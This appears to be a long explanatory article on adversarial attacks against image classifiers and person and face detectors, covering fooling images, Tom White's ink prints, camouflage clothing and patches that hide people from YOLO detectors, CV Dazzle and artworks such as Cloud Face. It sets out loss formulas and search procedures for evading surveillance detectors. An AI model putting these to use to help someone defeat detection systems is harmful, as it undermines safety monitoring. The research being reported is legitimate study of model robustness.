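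Text is often a good guide to what a picture shows, as on packaging and shop signs. The *Alignment Newsletter* describes a test in which Stanislav Fort added a handwritten label with the correct category to every CIFAR-10 test image. CLIP's accuracy rose from 87.37% to 100%. Imperceptible pixel changes could still make CLIP misclassify a correctly labeled image, but adding another copy of the label restored the correct answer.

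This makes reliance on text harder to remove without losing something useful. Hermann and colleagues reduced ResNet-50's reliance on texture somewhat without lowering its accuracy, but the text heads don't distinguish a misleading word from a helpful one, so removing them affects how the model handles both. In the November study, scrambled letters produced nearly the same ranking of heads as real words in the smallest CLIP model, which suggests that the heads respond to anything that looks like writing. Losing them matters little in a skin-lesion classifier, but a robot without them might be unable to tell apart two medicine bottles that differ only in their labels.

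## Evolved patterns and Tom White's ink prints

A computer can search for an image that gets a particular label without starting from a photograph. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune tried this with AlexNet in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014), hoping for recognisable pictures of ImageNet objects. Most of the results looked to them like static or abstract patterns, yet AlexNet often labelled these with near certainty. Researchers call such images fooling images.

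In late 2017 the artist Tom White, who teaches design at Victoria University of Wellington, began using a similar search to make ink prints. He came to believe that people and networks recognise the same abstract shapes. Nguyen and colleagues had let the computer set every pixel or generate whole patterns, while White allowed it only strokes of ink. This restriction may explain much of the difference between their conclusions.

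### Breeding images for a thousand labels

Nguyen and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes to images and keeps the ones that score best. Their version, MAP-Elites, works on all the labels at once:

1. Start with random images and, for each of the 1,000 labels, store the one that gets the highest confidence.
2. Pick a stored image at random and alter it at random.
3. Run the altered image through the classifier.
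4. For every label where it gets more confidence than the stored image, store it instead.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many thousands of times.

The search uses only the classifier's confidences, so it needs no weights or gradients. An altered copy of one class's image can by chance become the stored image for another class. If the stored "school bus" image has a confidence of 0.40 and an altered copy gets 0.35, the copy doesn't replace it. But if the copy also gets 0.20 for "taxi", and the stored taxi image has only 0.12, the copy becomes the new taxi image. Many of the images shared ancestors, and in a single run the images for three kinds of lizard looked much the same.

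The team tried two ways of storing an image. One, the direct encoding, lists the hue, saturation and brightness of each pixel, or 196,608 numbers for an image 256 pixels square. These numbers start as random noise, and at first each has a 10% chance of changing whenever the computer alters the image.

The other encoding is a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small neural network that takes a pixel's position and returns its colour. Evolution changes this network instead of the pixels. If the network sets brightness to sin(10y), where y is the height in the image, the image has horizontal stripes. Changing the 10 to 20 doubles the number of stripes, which would take tens of thousands of separate changes in the direct encoding. A bell-shaped function of the horizontal position gives a picture with matching left and right halves. CPPN images therefore tend to have symmetry and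 repetition, as many real objects do.

This encoding can produce recognizable pictures. On the website PicBreeder, visitors choose which CPPN images to breed from, and they had already bred pictures of things they could name. AlexNet's top label for these pictures often matched the name.

### How confident the classifiers were

On handwritten digits, both encodings quickly produced meaningless images that a small network labelled with 99.99% confidence. ImageNet was harder for the direct encoding. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence across the labels was 21.6%, although 45 labels had an image that scored at least 99%. The CPPN encoding reached a median of 88.1% in 5,000 generations.

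For comparison, *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2015) gives AlexNet's median confidence on the ImageNet validation photographs as 60.3%, and 86.7% on those it labelled correctly. AlexNet's confidence on a typical CPPN image was therefore about as high as on a photograph it labelled correctly.

Many of the CPPN images contained a fragment of the object. The "baseball" had red stitching on white, the "starfish" had orange against blue, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. The search rewards any feature that distinguishes one label from the other 999, so an image can score highly without the rest of the object. When Nguyen and colleagues erased some of the repeated elements, confidence often fell slightly. Extra copies apparently counted as extra evidence, as extra wheels would for a BagNet.

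In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) repeated the experiment on newer classifiers and added a simpler search. SPOOF starts with a black image and repeatedly changes one colour value of one pixel at random, keeping the change if the classifier's confidence in the target label rises. It makes 50,000 attempts for each label. The table shows the median confidence in per cent.

| Search | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
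|---|---|---|---|
| Direct encoding, original length | 25.9 | 28.7 | 95.1 |
| Direct encoding, longer search | 99.9 | 79.5 | 99.5 |
| CPPN, original length | 90.8 | 51.6 | 79.5 |
| CPPN, longer search | 99.2 | 81.8 | 92.4 |
| SPOOF | 96.9 | 98.0 | 99.6 |

AlexNet's apparent resistance to static disappeared when the search ran longer. SPOOF changed only about 1 to 4% of the pixels, so its images are nearly black, with scattered coloured dots. The vision transformer was the easiest of the three to fool with static or dots, even though transformers tend to rely more on shape than CNNs do when shape and texture conflict.

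### What high confidence far from photographs shows

Nguyen and colleagues explain the result by noting that classifiers learn to draw boundaries between categories. The region on the "starfish" side of those boundaries may be far larger than the part that photographs of starfish occupy, so an image deep inside the region can get high confidence without being near any photograph. A classifier estimates p(label | image), the probability of a label given the image. A generative model would also estimate p(image), the probability of coming across that image, and could discount its answer when p(image) was tiny. Nguyen and colleagues couldn't test this because the generative models of the time didn't work well on images as large as ImageNet's.

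A mathematical result supports this. Many networks use ReLU, a rule that replaces negative values with zero, so they are made up of linear pieces. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) showed in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that these networks almost always give high confidence for inputs far enough from the training data.

A straight line leading away from the photographs eventually stays within one linear piece, where every score changes at a constant rate. Suppose there are two labels with equal scores, and "cat" gains 0.3 per step while "dog" gains 0.2. After 10 steps the scores differ by 1, and the confidence in "cat" is 73%. After 100 steps they differ by 10, and the confidence is 99.995%, though no image along the line need look like a cat.

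Real images can't go that far, because pixel values stop at 0 and 255. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that this limit keeps confidence from rising arbitrarily close to 100%. The theorem therefore makes fooling images less surprising but doesn't prove that any particular classifier has them. Hein and colleagues also proposed a training method for images that looks for the most confident answer near each of many meaningless inputs and lowers its confidence. This greatly reduced confidence on such inputs with little effect on ordinary accuracy.

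Like the teapot classified as "cat" with 94% confidence, a fooling image shows that a classifier's confidence does not measure whether the object is present. The computer tried a huge number of images and kept those that scored highest, so fooling images don't show that meaningless images usually get high confidence.

Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (*SPOOK*, 2026) checked this with a version of the dot search for models that compare images with captions or with other images. On OpenCLIP, an openly available version of CLIP, they changed about 0.3% of the values in a white image. For 94% of the ImageNet labels, the resulting image matched the target label's caption better than any of the other 999. When they made the same number of changes at random, the target caption typically ranked near the middle of the list.

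A classifier fooled by an image may still have learned something about the object. Red stitching, for example, is a real sign of a baseball. The researchers relied on their own judgement that people wouldn't recognise the images. They noted that some did resemble their targets once a viewer knew the label, and later experiments showed such images to larger groups of people.

### Training against fooling images

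An obvious remedy is to give the classifier a label for meaningless images. Nguyen and colleagues added 9,000 fooling images to ImageNet as a 1,001st category and trained a new AlexNet. When they ran the CPPN search against it, the median confidence was 11.7%, compared with 88.1% before.

But the new network had learned to recognise a style. It put 45 of 70 PicBreeder images in the fooling category, although people had bred them to look like things. The remedy failed on handwritten digits. The researchers retrained the network repeatedly, adding new fooling images each time, but the search still reached a median confidence of 99.15% against the fifteenth network.

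Gupta, Adami and Dolson had less success on ImageNet. After they added a fooling category, the CPPN search still reached 84.0% on AlexNet, down from 90.8%, and its result on ResNet-50 rose from 51.6% to 60.1%. They retrained only the last layer, so the features that the search exploited were still there. This probably explains most of the difference from the earlier result. The only clear success was against static on ResNet-50, where the median fell from 79.5% to 2.6%. SPOOF, with three times as many attempts, reached at least 97% on all three retrained networks.

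Nguyen and colleagues also entered some of the CPPN images in the University of Wyoming's 40th Annual Juried Student Exhibition. The jury accepted 35.5% of the submissions and gave awards to 21.3%, including the fooling images. The university's art museum then displayed them beside work by people. The award shows that the jurors found the images worth looking at, but not that they recognised objects such as a starfish in them.

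### Strokes, ink and a camera

White wanted drawings that many networks, and with luck people too, would label correctly. He describes how he made the prints in *Synthetic Abstractions* (2018) and an earlier post, *Perception Engines*. The software has a drawing system, which determines what kinds of marks are possible, and an objective, which is usually a strong response to one ImageNet label. A random search changes the position, thickness or colour of strokes until several trained networks respond strongly to the design. Each design takes hundreds to thousands of rounds and many hours.

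White made the first prints on a Riso printer, which works much like screen printing and offered about six inks. The paper goes through once for each colour, so the layers never line up perfectly. The software tested each design with small random shifts between the layers, so a design that worked only in one exact alignment would score badly. It also simulated different viewing angles and different lighting, using photographs of the actual paper and inks for the lighting.

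White then photographed the finished print and gave the photograph to networks that had not guided the drawing. Four networks guided the drawing for his purple and black print of an electric fan, and nine others also ranked "electric fan" first.

The photograph matters because it changes almost every pixel value. Patterns made without such a test can be fragile. Mild compression or a small crop made most of the SPOOK images fail, and images made for one OpenCLIP network succeeded only 1.1% of the time on another that differed mainly in patch size. White's prints still worked after being printed in ink, photographed and shown to a different network, so the networks must have responded to something much coarser than individual pixels.

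### The tick that outscored every photograph

The best-documented print shows a tick. White used six networks to guide its creation: Inception-v3, MobileNet, NASNet, ResNet-50, VGG-16 and VGG-19. In *Shared Visual Abstractions*, White (2019) reports that a photograph of the print got very high scores for "tick" from all 13 networks tested, including seven not used to make it. One of the seven, InceptionResNetV2, had a stronger "tick" response to the print than to any of the 50 tick photographs in ImageNet's validation set.

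White compares the print to a Platonic ideal, a form that represents the category better than any real example. But a high score doesn't show that an image is an ideal form, because computer-optimised images often outscore photographs. AlexNet's confidence was higher for the typical CPPN image than for the typical validation photograph. In the SPOOK experiment, nearly blank images had an average similarity of 0.33 to their target captions, compared with 0.27 for real photographs, even though the image for a spaniel was only a few hundred coloured dots on white.

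The tick print is unusual because it outscored the photographs on a network White had not used to make it. Nguyen and colleagues had found much weaker transfer between network designs, with AlexNet giving the intended label to 20.7% of the images evolved for GoogLeNet. Using six networks and simulating changes in light and angle probably helped White's print transfer.

The 13 networks were not fully independent. They had all learned from the same ImageNet photographs, which tends to give networks similar features, and InceptionResNetV2 combines ideas from two of the designs that guided the print. White wrote that DenseNet, which also recognised the tick, did not exist when he made the print, but its designers had published it in 2016. The tick is a single striking print, so it can't show how often the method works this well.

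### Prints shown to commercial services

Commercial services are a harder test because their training images are secret. For one print, White trained networks on more than a thousand photographs of human eyes and used the networks to guide a drawing. Google's Vision API, which labels images sent by customers, gave the drawing labels including "Face", "Eye", "Eyebrow" and "Eyelash".

This is good evidence that the drawing works outside ImageNet. It is less clear whether the drawing fooled Google's system, because Google's training images may include drawings, and "eye" is a reasonable answer for a drawing of an eye.

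Results with other prints were mixed. Google labelled a print of a cello "cello", while Amazon's Rekognition service labelled it modern art or possibly a letterform such as an ampersand. White accepted both as reasonable interpretations.

White also made two prints that content filters would reject. Amazon labelled photographs of both "Explicit Nudity", Google rated them "Racy", and Yahoo's filter marked them as not safe for work. White had adjusted the designs against these three filters, so their agreement doesn't show whether the prints would set off others. He wasn't sure they would, and had no idea why the bright shapes set off these three.

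### Twelve students and four labels

White's claim about people grew stronger over time. A statement for the first series, on AI Art Online's page for *The Treachery of ImageNet*, suggested that networks share these forms with one another "and perhaps across humans as well". *Shared Visual Abstractions* treats the point as confirmed by a survey.

White showed 12 students four pairs of drawings, each pair made for one ImageNet category. For each pair, the students chose between chicken, tripod, cabbage and starfish. All 12 matched all four pairs correctly.

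Someone guessing at random, using each label once, would get all four right one time in 24, so the chance of all 12 students doing so by luck is negligible. They must have seen something in the drawings that matched the labels.

But the task was easy. The four objects have very different outlines, and the students saw two drawings of each and were told that the shapes represented a real object. Someone who would never have thought of a starfish could still decide that a shape with several arms was a starfish and not a cabbage, and anyone sure of three answers could get the fourth by elimination. The networks had to choose among a thousand labels. A test with four choices can show that a drawing and a label go together, but to show that people recognise the drawings, researchers would have to ask them to name the objects without help.

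Other accounts of the prints describe the opposite experience. In *What algorithmic art can teach us about artificial intelligence*, Vincent (2018) wrote that people see haphazard lines and blobs in images that networks classify as fans and lawnmowers. A text for a 2023 exhibition of White's *Perception Engines* likewise calls the images abstract to people but meaningful to machines. Both kinds of account may be fair, since a viewer can see no object in a print at first and then find it easily after reading the title.

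### Who chose the shapes

Perception Engines draws the strokes in any one run "with no human intervention", as a description carried by The Future of Indeterminacy, a university art project, says of the whole process of turning training photographs into an abstract image. White makes other choices himself. Vincent reports that he sets the colours and line thickness and rejects prints that aren't aesthetically pleasing, and White also chose which drawings to put in the survey. An artist who picks the more attractive prints may well favour those that look like something, which would make the networks' drawings seem more human than they usually are. Nobody has reported how the rejected prints would do.

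The strokes probably matter even more. A search that can set every pixel usually produces static, but White's could only move thick lines of ink, so it had to use contours and large areas of colour, which people can also see. White concluded from the prints that the system was expressing knowledge of global structure, independent of surface texture. But the drawing system could produce little texture, so the prints can't show what the networks rely on in photographs. ResNet-50 and VGG-16, two of the six networks behind the tick, mostly classified images by texture rather than shape when the two conflicted.

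Several networks can agree on a label for an image that people don't recognise. Nguyen and colleagues evolved CPPN images against three networks at once, and for 231 of the 1,000 labels the average confidence reached 90% or more. They counted these as fooling images too.

White's cello print shows another shape behind the parallel lines of the strings, and he attributes it to the cellists in the training photographs. A person knows that the player isn't part of the instrument, but a network trained mostly on photographs of the two together has no basis for separating them. BagNets similarly recognised a tench by an angler's fingers. The print is a good way to show what was in the training photographs because the network's representation of a cello differs from ours.

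A fair test of the claim that people and networks share abstractions would show people every drawing made for a random set of labels and ask them to type what they see. To find out how much the strokes contribute, researchers could run the same search against the same six networks, once with pixels and once with ink strokes. If people could name only the ink versions, the drawing system would be the main reason they recognize the prints.

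### Destroying an image while keeping its label

White's survey tests whether people can understand a network's label for a drawing. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, July 2026) measured how badly people can fail to understand a classifier's labels. Borji started with photographs that a classifier labelled correctly and altered them heavily without changing the label.

The method turns an ordinary attack around. Each step lowers the loss for the correct label, and if the image is still too close to the original, the software pushes it further away:

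- ordinary attack: change the image by at most ε, and make the label wrong
- Borji's attack: change the image by at least ε, and keep the label

Borji measures ε as the total change to an image, as Ilyas and colleagues did. On a CIFAR-10 image, an ε of 16, spread evenly, changes each color value by about 74 on the 0–255 scale. Five people identified what the altered images showed or answered that they couldn't tell. Borji also tested a second network, VGG-11, on the images and made a control set with random noise of the same total size. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

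| Viewer and images | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked network (ResNet-18), altered images | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| People, altered images | 85 | 88 | 63 | 37 | 8 |
| People, random noise | 85 | 81 | 50 | 44 | 5 |
| VGG-11, altered images | 93 | 96.5 | 80 | 64 | 48.5 |
| VGG-11, random noise | 93 | 54 | 20 | 15 | 14.5 |

People and networks can disagree about an image in two ways. With the panda, people still see the right animal, but the network gets it wrong. Borji's images test for the opposite case, in which the network keeps its label after people can no longer see any reason for it. Fooling images also get labels that people see no reason for, although they never had a correct one.

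The row of 100s results from the experiment's design, because Borji kept only images whose label stayed the same, so it doesn't show that ResNet-18 sees better than people do. The experiment's findings are the human figures, which are rough. The last one is based on 12 answers, of which one was right. People did about as badly with random noise, so they may have failed simply because so much of the picture was gone.

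On CIFAR-10, VGG-11 did far better on the altered images than on noise, so some usable signal survived. Hardly any survived on larger photographs from ten ImageNet categories. VGG-16 kept the label for only about a tenth of the images made on ResNet-152 at a total change of 30, and for none at 100. Like the SPOOK images and unlike the tick, these images worked on the network they were made on but largely failed on another.

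Two detectors that looked for unusually low confidence or weak scores flagged none of the altered CIFAR-10 images. A third, which compared the network's internal numbers with those for ordinary photographs, flagged all of them at first. Its detection rate fell to zero when Borji added that comparison to the attack. Adversarial training didn't help either. A network trained this way kept 45% accuracy under projected gradient descent but still gave every heavily altered image its original label.

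## Simon Weckert's shirt and other patterns made to hide people and artworks

White's prints made networks identify an object in a few strokes of ink, while Simon Weckert's shirt is meant to make a detector miss the person wearing it. The Berlin artist released Digital Camouflage, a button-down shirt with blurry green and pink shapes, in August 2026. He presented it as a response to cameras the police were installing at Kottbusser Tor, a busy Berlin transit hub. According to Upworthy's *Berlin is putting AI cameras on its streets*, software analyzes the video and alerts officers to fights and other emergencies.

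In *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, Koebler (2026) describes trying the shirt in front of a camera connected to a large screen. The software drew a green box labelled "PERSON" around Koebler. The box vanished when Koebler held up the shirt and came back when Koebler took it away.

### Searching for the pattern

The detector in these demonstrations belongs to YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a widely used open-source family. Weckert described the search in an interview for Dezeen's *Simon Weckert creates Digital Camouflage shirt to avoid AI video surveillance*:

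1. Generate a pattern.
2. Show it to the detector.
3. Measure how confidently the detector still finds a person.
4. Adjust the pattern and repeat until the confidence collapses.

A detector reports only boxes whose confidence is above a threshold, so a pattern can hide its wearer without lowering the confidence to zero. If the threshold is 0.5, a pattern that lowers the confidence from 0.9 to 0.45 makes the box disappear. An operator could lower the threshold to find the wearer again, but would then get more false alarms.

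Weckert's pattern depends on earlier research. In *Digital Camouflage* (2026), he credits the open-source system from *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2022). That system uses gradients to calculate how to change the pattern, although Weckert's description sounds like trial and error.

Weckert told Dezeen that a person is "a bundle of visual statistics" to the machine. A detector has learned only what people look like in its training images. Its early layers pick up edges and textures, and its deeper layers pick up the outline of the head and shoulders. In his view, the shirt's strong colours overwhelm the early layers, while its overlapping shapes break up the outline of the body.

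The general point is right, since detectors do learn from labelled images. The explanation of this particular pattern is a guess, because Weckert has published no test that separates the effects of the colours and the shapes. On his project page, he gives no success rates and doesn't name the version of YOLO, but he warns that results depend on the model, distance, angle and lighting. Some of the pictures there are labelled as AI-generated, so they can't serve as evidence. Koebler's trial is better evidence, but Koebler held the shirt up instead of wearing it and doesn't mention trying an ordinary shirt for comparison.

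### Why a physical pattern is harder to make

Someone who prints a pattern on a shirt can't set every pixel value the model receives, as they could by altering a digital image. The printer may shift the colours, and the light and the camera change them again. At a distance, fine details merge into a few pixels. Part of the pattern disappears when the wearer turns, and the cloth folds with every movement. A faint perturbation like the one on the panda often stops working after much smaller changes than these.

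Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by including the changes in the search. Their method, expectation over transformation, looks for a surface that works on average over many simulated views. With x for the original surface colours, x' for the altered ones and t for a randomly chosen view, the task is

choose x' to maximise the average over t of [ log p(target | t(x')) − λ × difference between t(x') and t(x) ]

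The first term rewards confidence in the target label. The second penalises visible changes, and λ sets how much they count.

With only two views and without the second term, a surface that gets a confidence of 0.99 from the front and 0.01 from the side has an average logarithm of −2.31. A surface that gets 0.6 from both has an average of −0.51. The search would choose the second surface, although its best view is much less convincing, because a very low confidence from one view greatly lowers the average logarithm.

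In each round, the computer draws 40 views of the object with different positions, lighting and backgrounds. Each pixel in a view is a weighted sum of the object's surface colours plus a constant. The computer can therefore trace the gradient from each view back to the surface and change the colours in the direction that helps most on average.

### The turtle and the baseball

The researchers used this method to 3D-print a turtle that Inception-v3 would label "rifle", a target they had picked at random. Of 100 photographs taken from many angles, the classifier labelled 82 "rifle", gave 16 another wrong label and labelled two correctly. A baseball with "espresso" as its target worked less often, with 59 photographs labelled "espresso", 31 given another wrong label and 10 labelled correctly. The classifier always labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly.

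When the classifier didn't output the target label, it often output a related one, such as "revolver" or "holster" for the turtle. This fits the idea that such perturbations add features of the target category, but doesn't prove it.

The turtle shows that an adversarial object can still fool a classifier when the viewpoint changes. This was easier to achieve because the researchers had the classifier's weights and because a turtle, unlike a shirt, doesn't fold. Covering a wider range of views also requires a larger perturbation, so an object that has to work almost anywhere will usually look more visibly altered.

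### A sticker that says toaster to a classifier

An attacker who doesn't mind visible changes can drop the second term of the formula. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, searched for a round, colourful sticker that would make a classifier answer "toaster" whatever else was in the picture:

choose patch p to maximise the average of log p(toaster | image with p pasted in)

The average covers random photographs and random positions, sizes and rotations of the patch, so the attacker doesn't need to know the scene in advance. VGG-16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With the printed sticker beside the banana, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. In digital tests, such patches worked far better than a picture of a real toaster.

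Brown and colleagues made this patch using five ImageNet networks, including VGG-16. It also had some effect on a phone app they hadn't used to make it, but only when it filled a large part of the picture.

"Adversarial Patch" suggests that its toaster patch works because a classifier must give one label to a photograph that may show several things, so the patch only has to stand out more than the banana beside it. A detector can label both, so the paper predicts that it would find a toaster and still label the banana correctly. Hiding a person therefore takes a different kind of patch.

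### Hiding behind a square of cardboard

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, made such a patch for the detector YOLOv2. This detector gives each candidate box a score for containing any object at all, called objectness, and a separate score for each category. The researchers pasted a patch onto photographs of people and changed its pixels to lower

loss = highest objectness + α × unprintable colours + β × contrast between neighbouring pixels

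The last two terms favour printable colours and smooth areas that a camera can pick up. The researchers also tried lowering the "person" score instead of the objectness score, or lowering the product of the two. The table shows how many people YOLOv2 still detected.

| Patch | People detected (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| Random noise | 87.1 |
| Made to lower the "person" score | 77.6 |
| Made to lower both scores | 39.3 |
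| Made to lower objectness | 26.5 |

The first figure is 100% because the researchers treated the detector's boxes on the unaltered photographs as the correct answers. Lowering the "person" score tended to change the box's category rather than remove the box. One patch made to lower both scores ended up looking like a teddy bear, and the "teddy bear" category seemed to outweigh "person".

These figures come from patches pasted in by computer. A printed version about 40 centimetres square also hid people in video, but Thys and colleagues didn't measure how often. The holder had to keep it near the middle of the body.

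The patch covers only part of the torso and leaves the outline of the head, arms and legs visible. A pattern therefore doesn't have to break up a person's outline, as Weckert says his does, to hide them from this kind of detector.

### From cardboard to clothes

In *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World* (2019), Xu, Zhang and colleagues found that the earlier patch worked only 18% of the time when printed on a T-shirt. They searched for a new pattern while simulating wrinkles, using a formula that moves a few points on the cloth and bends the rest smoothly between them. The resulting shirt succeeded against YOLOv2 57% of the time when someone wore it, and 74% of the time in digital tests.

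A single patch still fails when the wearer turns and the camera sees only a piece of it. The system Weckert used therefore makes a repeating pattern, any part of which should work by itself. The right edge of each unit continues into the left edge of the next, and the bottom into the top. To design the unit, the computer takes samples of the pattern from random positions, including across the joins, and changes the unit to lower the detector's confidence on all of them.

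Hu and colleagues had a tailor make clothes from the printed cloth. Three people wore them indoors and outdoors, turning slowly two metres from a camera, which gave 192 video frames per garment. The researchers counted a frame as a success if the detector drew no box around the person with a confidence above the threshold, and averaged the results over nine thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. For example, if the best box has a confidence of 0.35, the attack fails at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and succeeds at the other six thresholds, so the frame scores 6/9, or 67%.

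The T-shirt made for YOLOv2 scored 74%, while cloth with a repeating pattern of random colours scored 9%. Bright colours and a busy pattern evidently have little effect on their own, which supports Weckert's view that the colours and shapes have to work together.

The T-shirt nearly always worked from the front and back but did worse from the side, where less of the cloth was visible. A dress scored 89% and a skirt only 29%. The T-shirt's score fell with distance, from 79% at 1.6 metres to 26% at seven metres. The camera in the main tests was only 1.38 metres above the ground. Street cameras usually look down from further away, so such clothes would probably work less well against them than in those tests.

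Later clothes are less conspicuous. Hu, Chu and colleagues (2023) made T-shirts and trousers that resemble ordinary camouflage. *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling* reports high success rates for these clothes against several detectors.

### When the camera uses another detector

The 2022 study also tested clothes made for one detector on others. The table shows the scores in per cent.

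| Clothes made for | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN | Mask R-CNN | RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 74.3 | 52.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 18.2 |
| YOLOv3 | 51.8 | 70.1 | 1.4 | 3.7 | 45.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | 61.7 | 23.7 | 93.0 | 84.8 | 90.0 |
| Mask R-CNN | 54.7 | 35.9 | 87.3 | 85.5 | 83.8 |

Clothes made for Faster R-CNN often hid people from YOLOv2 as well, but none made for YOLOv2 worked on Faster R-CNN. The two YOLO models were therefore poor choices for designing clothes that would fool many detectors. Weckert also used YOLO, though perhaps a version with different weaknesses.

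Newer versions of YOLO resist the old patterns too. *AdvSerial* (2026) reports that recall (the share of people found) stayed above 95% on versions 8, 10 and 12 when tested against older patterns made with YOLOv2, including one for T-shirts. The paper's new method lowered recall to 63.8% on version 8 and 67.1% on version 10, so both detectors still found about two people in three.

One remedy is to design a pattern against several detectors at once, as Wu, Lim and colleagues did for posters and clothes in *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019). According to Fast Company Middle East, the security specialist Bill Swearingen ran 31.7 million digital tests for a project called noRecognition to find patterns that confuse many models at once. *AdvTiles* (2026), which builds camouflage from small adjustable tiles, reports an average success rate of 86.2% across several detectors. But an average can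 hide differences as large as those in the table, so it doesn't guarantee that a garment will work on an unknown camera.

Weckert accepts that the pattern will become outdated. He told Koebler that each new version of YOLO will get a new pattern, much as fashion has summer and winter collections.

### CV Dazzle and an older face detector

The artist Adam Harvey created CV Dazzle in 2010 as his master's thesis at New York University. It uses bold make-up and hairstyles to stop software from detecting a face that people can still see clearly. Harvey calls it the first documented camouflage to successfully attack a computer vision algorithm.

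A common face detector of the time, Viola–Jones, compared the brightness of neighbouring rectangles. Eyes are usually darker than the cheeks below them, for example, and the bridge of the nose is lighter than the eyes. A designer who knew this could disturb these contrasts by hand, with dark make-up on a cheek or hair across the nose.

CNNs later replaced such detectors. A look that disturbs a few known contrasts may still leave a CNN plenty of other evidence of a face, and it is hard to tell from the network's weights which contrasts to change. In 2020, Harvey designed new looks specifically to defeat CNN-based face recognition. Weckert's method reflects the same change. He told Dezeen that nobody can design against machine perception by eye, so he used the detector's responses to guide the pattern.

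### A better demonstration than a disguise

The box around Koebler vanished, and one such failure is enough to show that a popular detector can miss a person in plain sight. To serve as a disguise, the shirt would have to work on every camera for as long as the wearer is in view.

If a shirt hid its wearer in 74% of frames, and the frames were independent, the wearer's chance of escaping detection in all ten frames of a ten-frame sequence would be 0.74¹⁰, or about 5%. The real chance would be higher because neighbouring frames look alike, but a system that needs only one detection would still have a large advantage.

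Weckert doesn't know whether the shirt works at Kottbusser Tor, because the police haven't said which software they use. The cameras there began a four-week trial in early November 2026. Upworthy reports that the system doesn't use face recognition, but that officers who receive an alert see the footage. If someone nearby set off an alert, the officers would also see the wearer, whose shirt is easy to notice.

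Dorn (2026), in *A Vividly Patterned Digital Camouflage Shirt Designed to Confuse AI Detection Systems*, quotes the project's own description as "an art project – not a security product". The project's political argument is that cities are installing systems that outsiders can't test. The secrecy supports that argument whether or not the shirt would fool the Berlin cameras. But Weckert goes too far in asking how much people should trust untestable systems that "can be undone by a piece of fabric", because the demonstrations establish this only for YOLO.

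### Glaze and Nightshade

Some artists use perturbations to protect their pictures. Glaze, a free program from the University of Chicago, makes barely visible changes to an artwork that are meant to make it look very different to an image generator, so that a generator trained on it can't copy the artist's style. Nightshade, from the same team, is meant to teach the generator something false, such as that a dog is a cat. Both act on a model's training, whereas the shirt acts on a detector that has already been trained. An AFP report carried by TRT World before Nightshade's release put Glaze's downloads at 1.6 million, but that figure doesn't show how well it protects artists. The illustrator Paloma McClain predicted that Nightshade would have a noticeable effect if enough artists put altered images online. Lasting protection is harder for a picture than for a shirt. Weckert can print a new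 pattern for the next detector, but an artist can't change copies that other people have already saved, and a developer can resize or filter those copies before training a newer model. Faint perturbations are fragile, so a protective one has to survive this processing and still work on later models.

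## Artworks about false faces and invented categories

Weckert's shirt makes a detector miss a person who is in plain view. Some artists have worked with the opposite error, in which a detector finds someone who isn't there. Cloud Face (2012), by the Seoul duo Shinseungback Kimyonghun, is a series of photographs of clouds that a face detector marked as human faces. The duo consists of the engineer Shin Seung Back and the artist Kim Yong Hun.

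### Clouds marked as faces

The duo told Gizmodo that the idea came from an earlier experiment in which they hung a webcam out of a window on a fishing rod to capture people's faces. The software found a fair number of faces, but it also picked out trees and grass, so they tried it on the sky. Elektra's *Cloud Face* describes a real-time version from 2015 that uses a live camera in Seoul, a face detector and four square screens.

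A face detector that checks pictures of the sky has a great many chances to be wrong. Suppose it checks 10,000 boxes of different sizes and positions in each picture and wrongly reports a face in one box out of ten million. At one picture a second, it would check 288 million boxes in eight hours and report about 29 faces. Even a very accurate detector could therefore produce enough false faces to fill a gallery. The collected images show that these mistakes happen, but working out how often requires a count of all the pictures the camera took.

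In their statement at the Elektra Virtual Museum, the artists say that the clouds often look like faces to people too, but that people know they are imagining the faces. By contrast, people saw nothing in the static that AlexNet labelled with near certainty. The face detector probably responded to features that people also use, such as dark patches where the eyes and mouth would be.

When a face detector mistakes a cloud for a face, the error is obvious to a person but not at all to the machine, according to Science Gallery Dublin's *Cloud Face*. One reason is that a person can answer "a cloud that looks like a face", while the detector can only report a face or nothing.

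### Portraits that detectors miss

For Nonfacial Portrait, the duo reversed the task and had painters make portraits that people recognise as faces but face detectors do not. A conventional likeness would probably be detected, so the painters had to find changes that would stop a detector from finding the face while still letting people see it, much as CV Dazzle did with make-up and hair.

If people can recognise the subject of a painting but a detector can't, the detector relies on something that people can do without. The painting alone doesn't show what this is, because a painter usually changes the colours, outlines and proportions together. To find out, someone would have to restore them one at a time and run the detector after each change.

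A detector might also miss a painted face because it learned from photographs, but a later work by the duo suggests that paint alone does not always prevent detection. PetaPixel's *How AI Sees Us* (2025) describes Analytic Portrait, in which they ran 14 vision algorithms on each portrait and combined the results into a multicoloured wireframe. One of the algorithms is a face detector that supplies the position of the face, and one of the portraits is the Mona Lisa. The series shows what such algorithms extract from a face instead of collecting their errors.

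### Threshold or features

As with Weckert's shirt, lowering a detector's threshold finds more of what it missed but also causes more false alarms. Suppose a face detector with a threshold of 0.5 gives a cloud a confidence of 0.6 and a painted portrait 0.3. No threshold would classify both correctly, because the cloud scores higher than the portrait, so the fault lies in the features the detector has learned. If the cloud had scored 0.3 and the portrait 0.45, lowering the threshold to 0.4 would have corrected the error. Cloud Face and Nonfacial Portrait show only which side of the threshold each picture fell on, not whether the features or the threshold was at fault.

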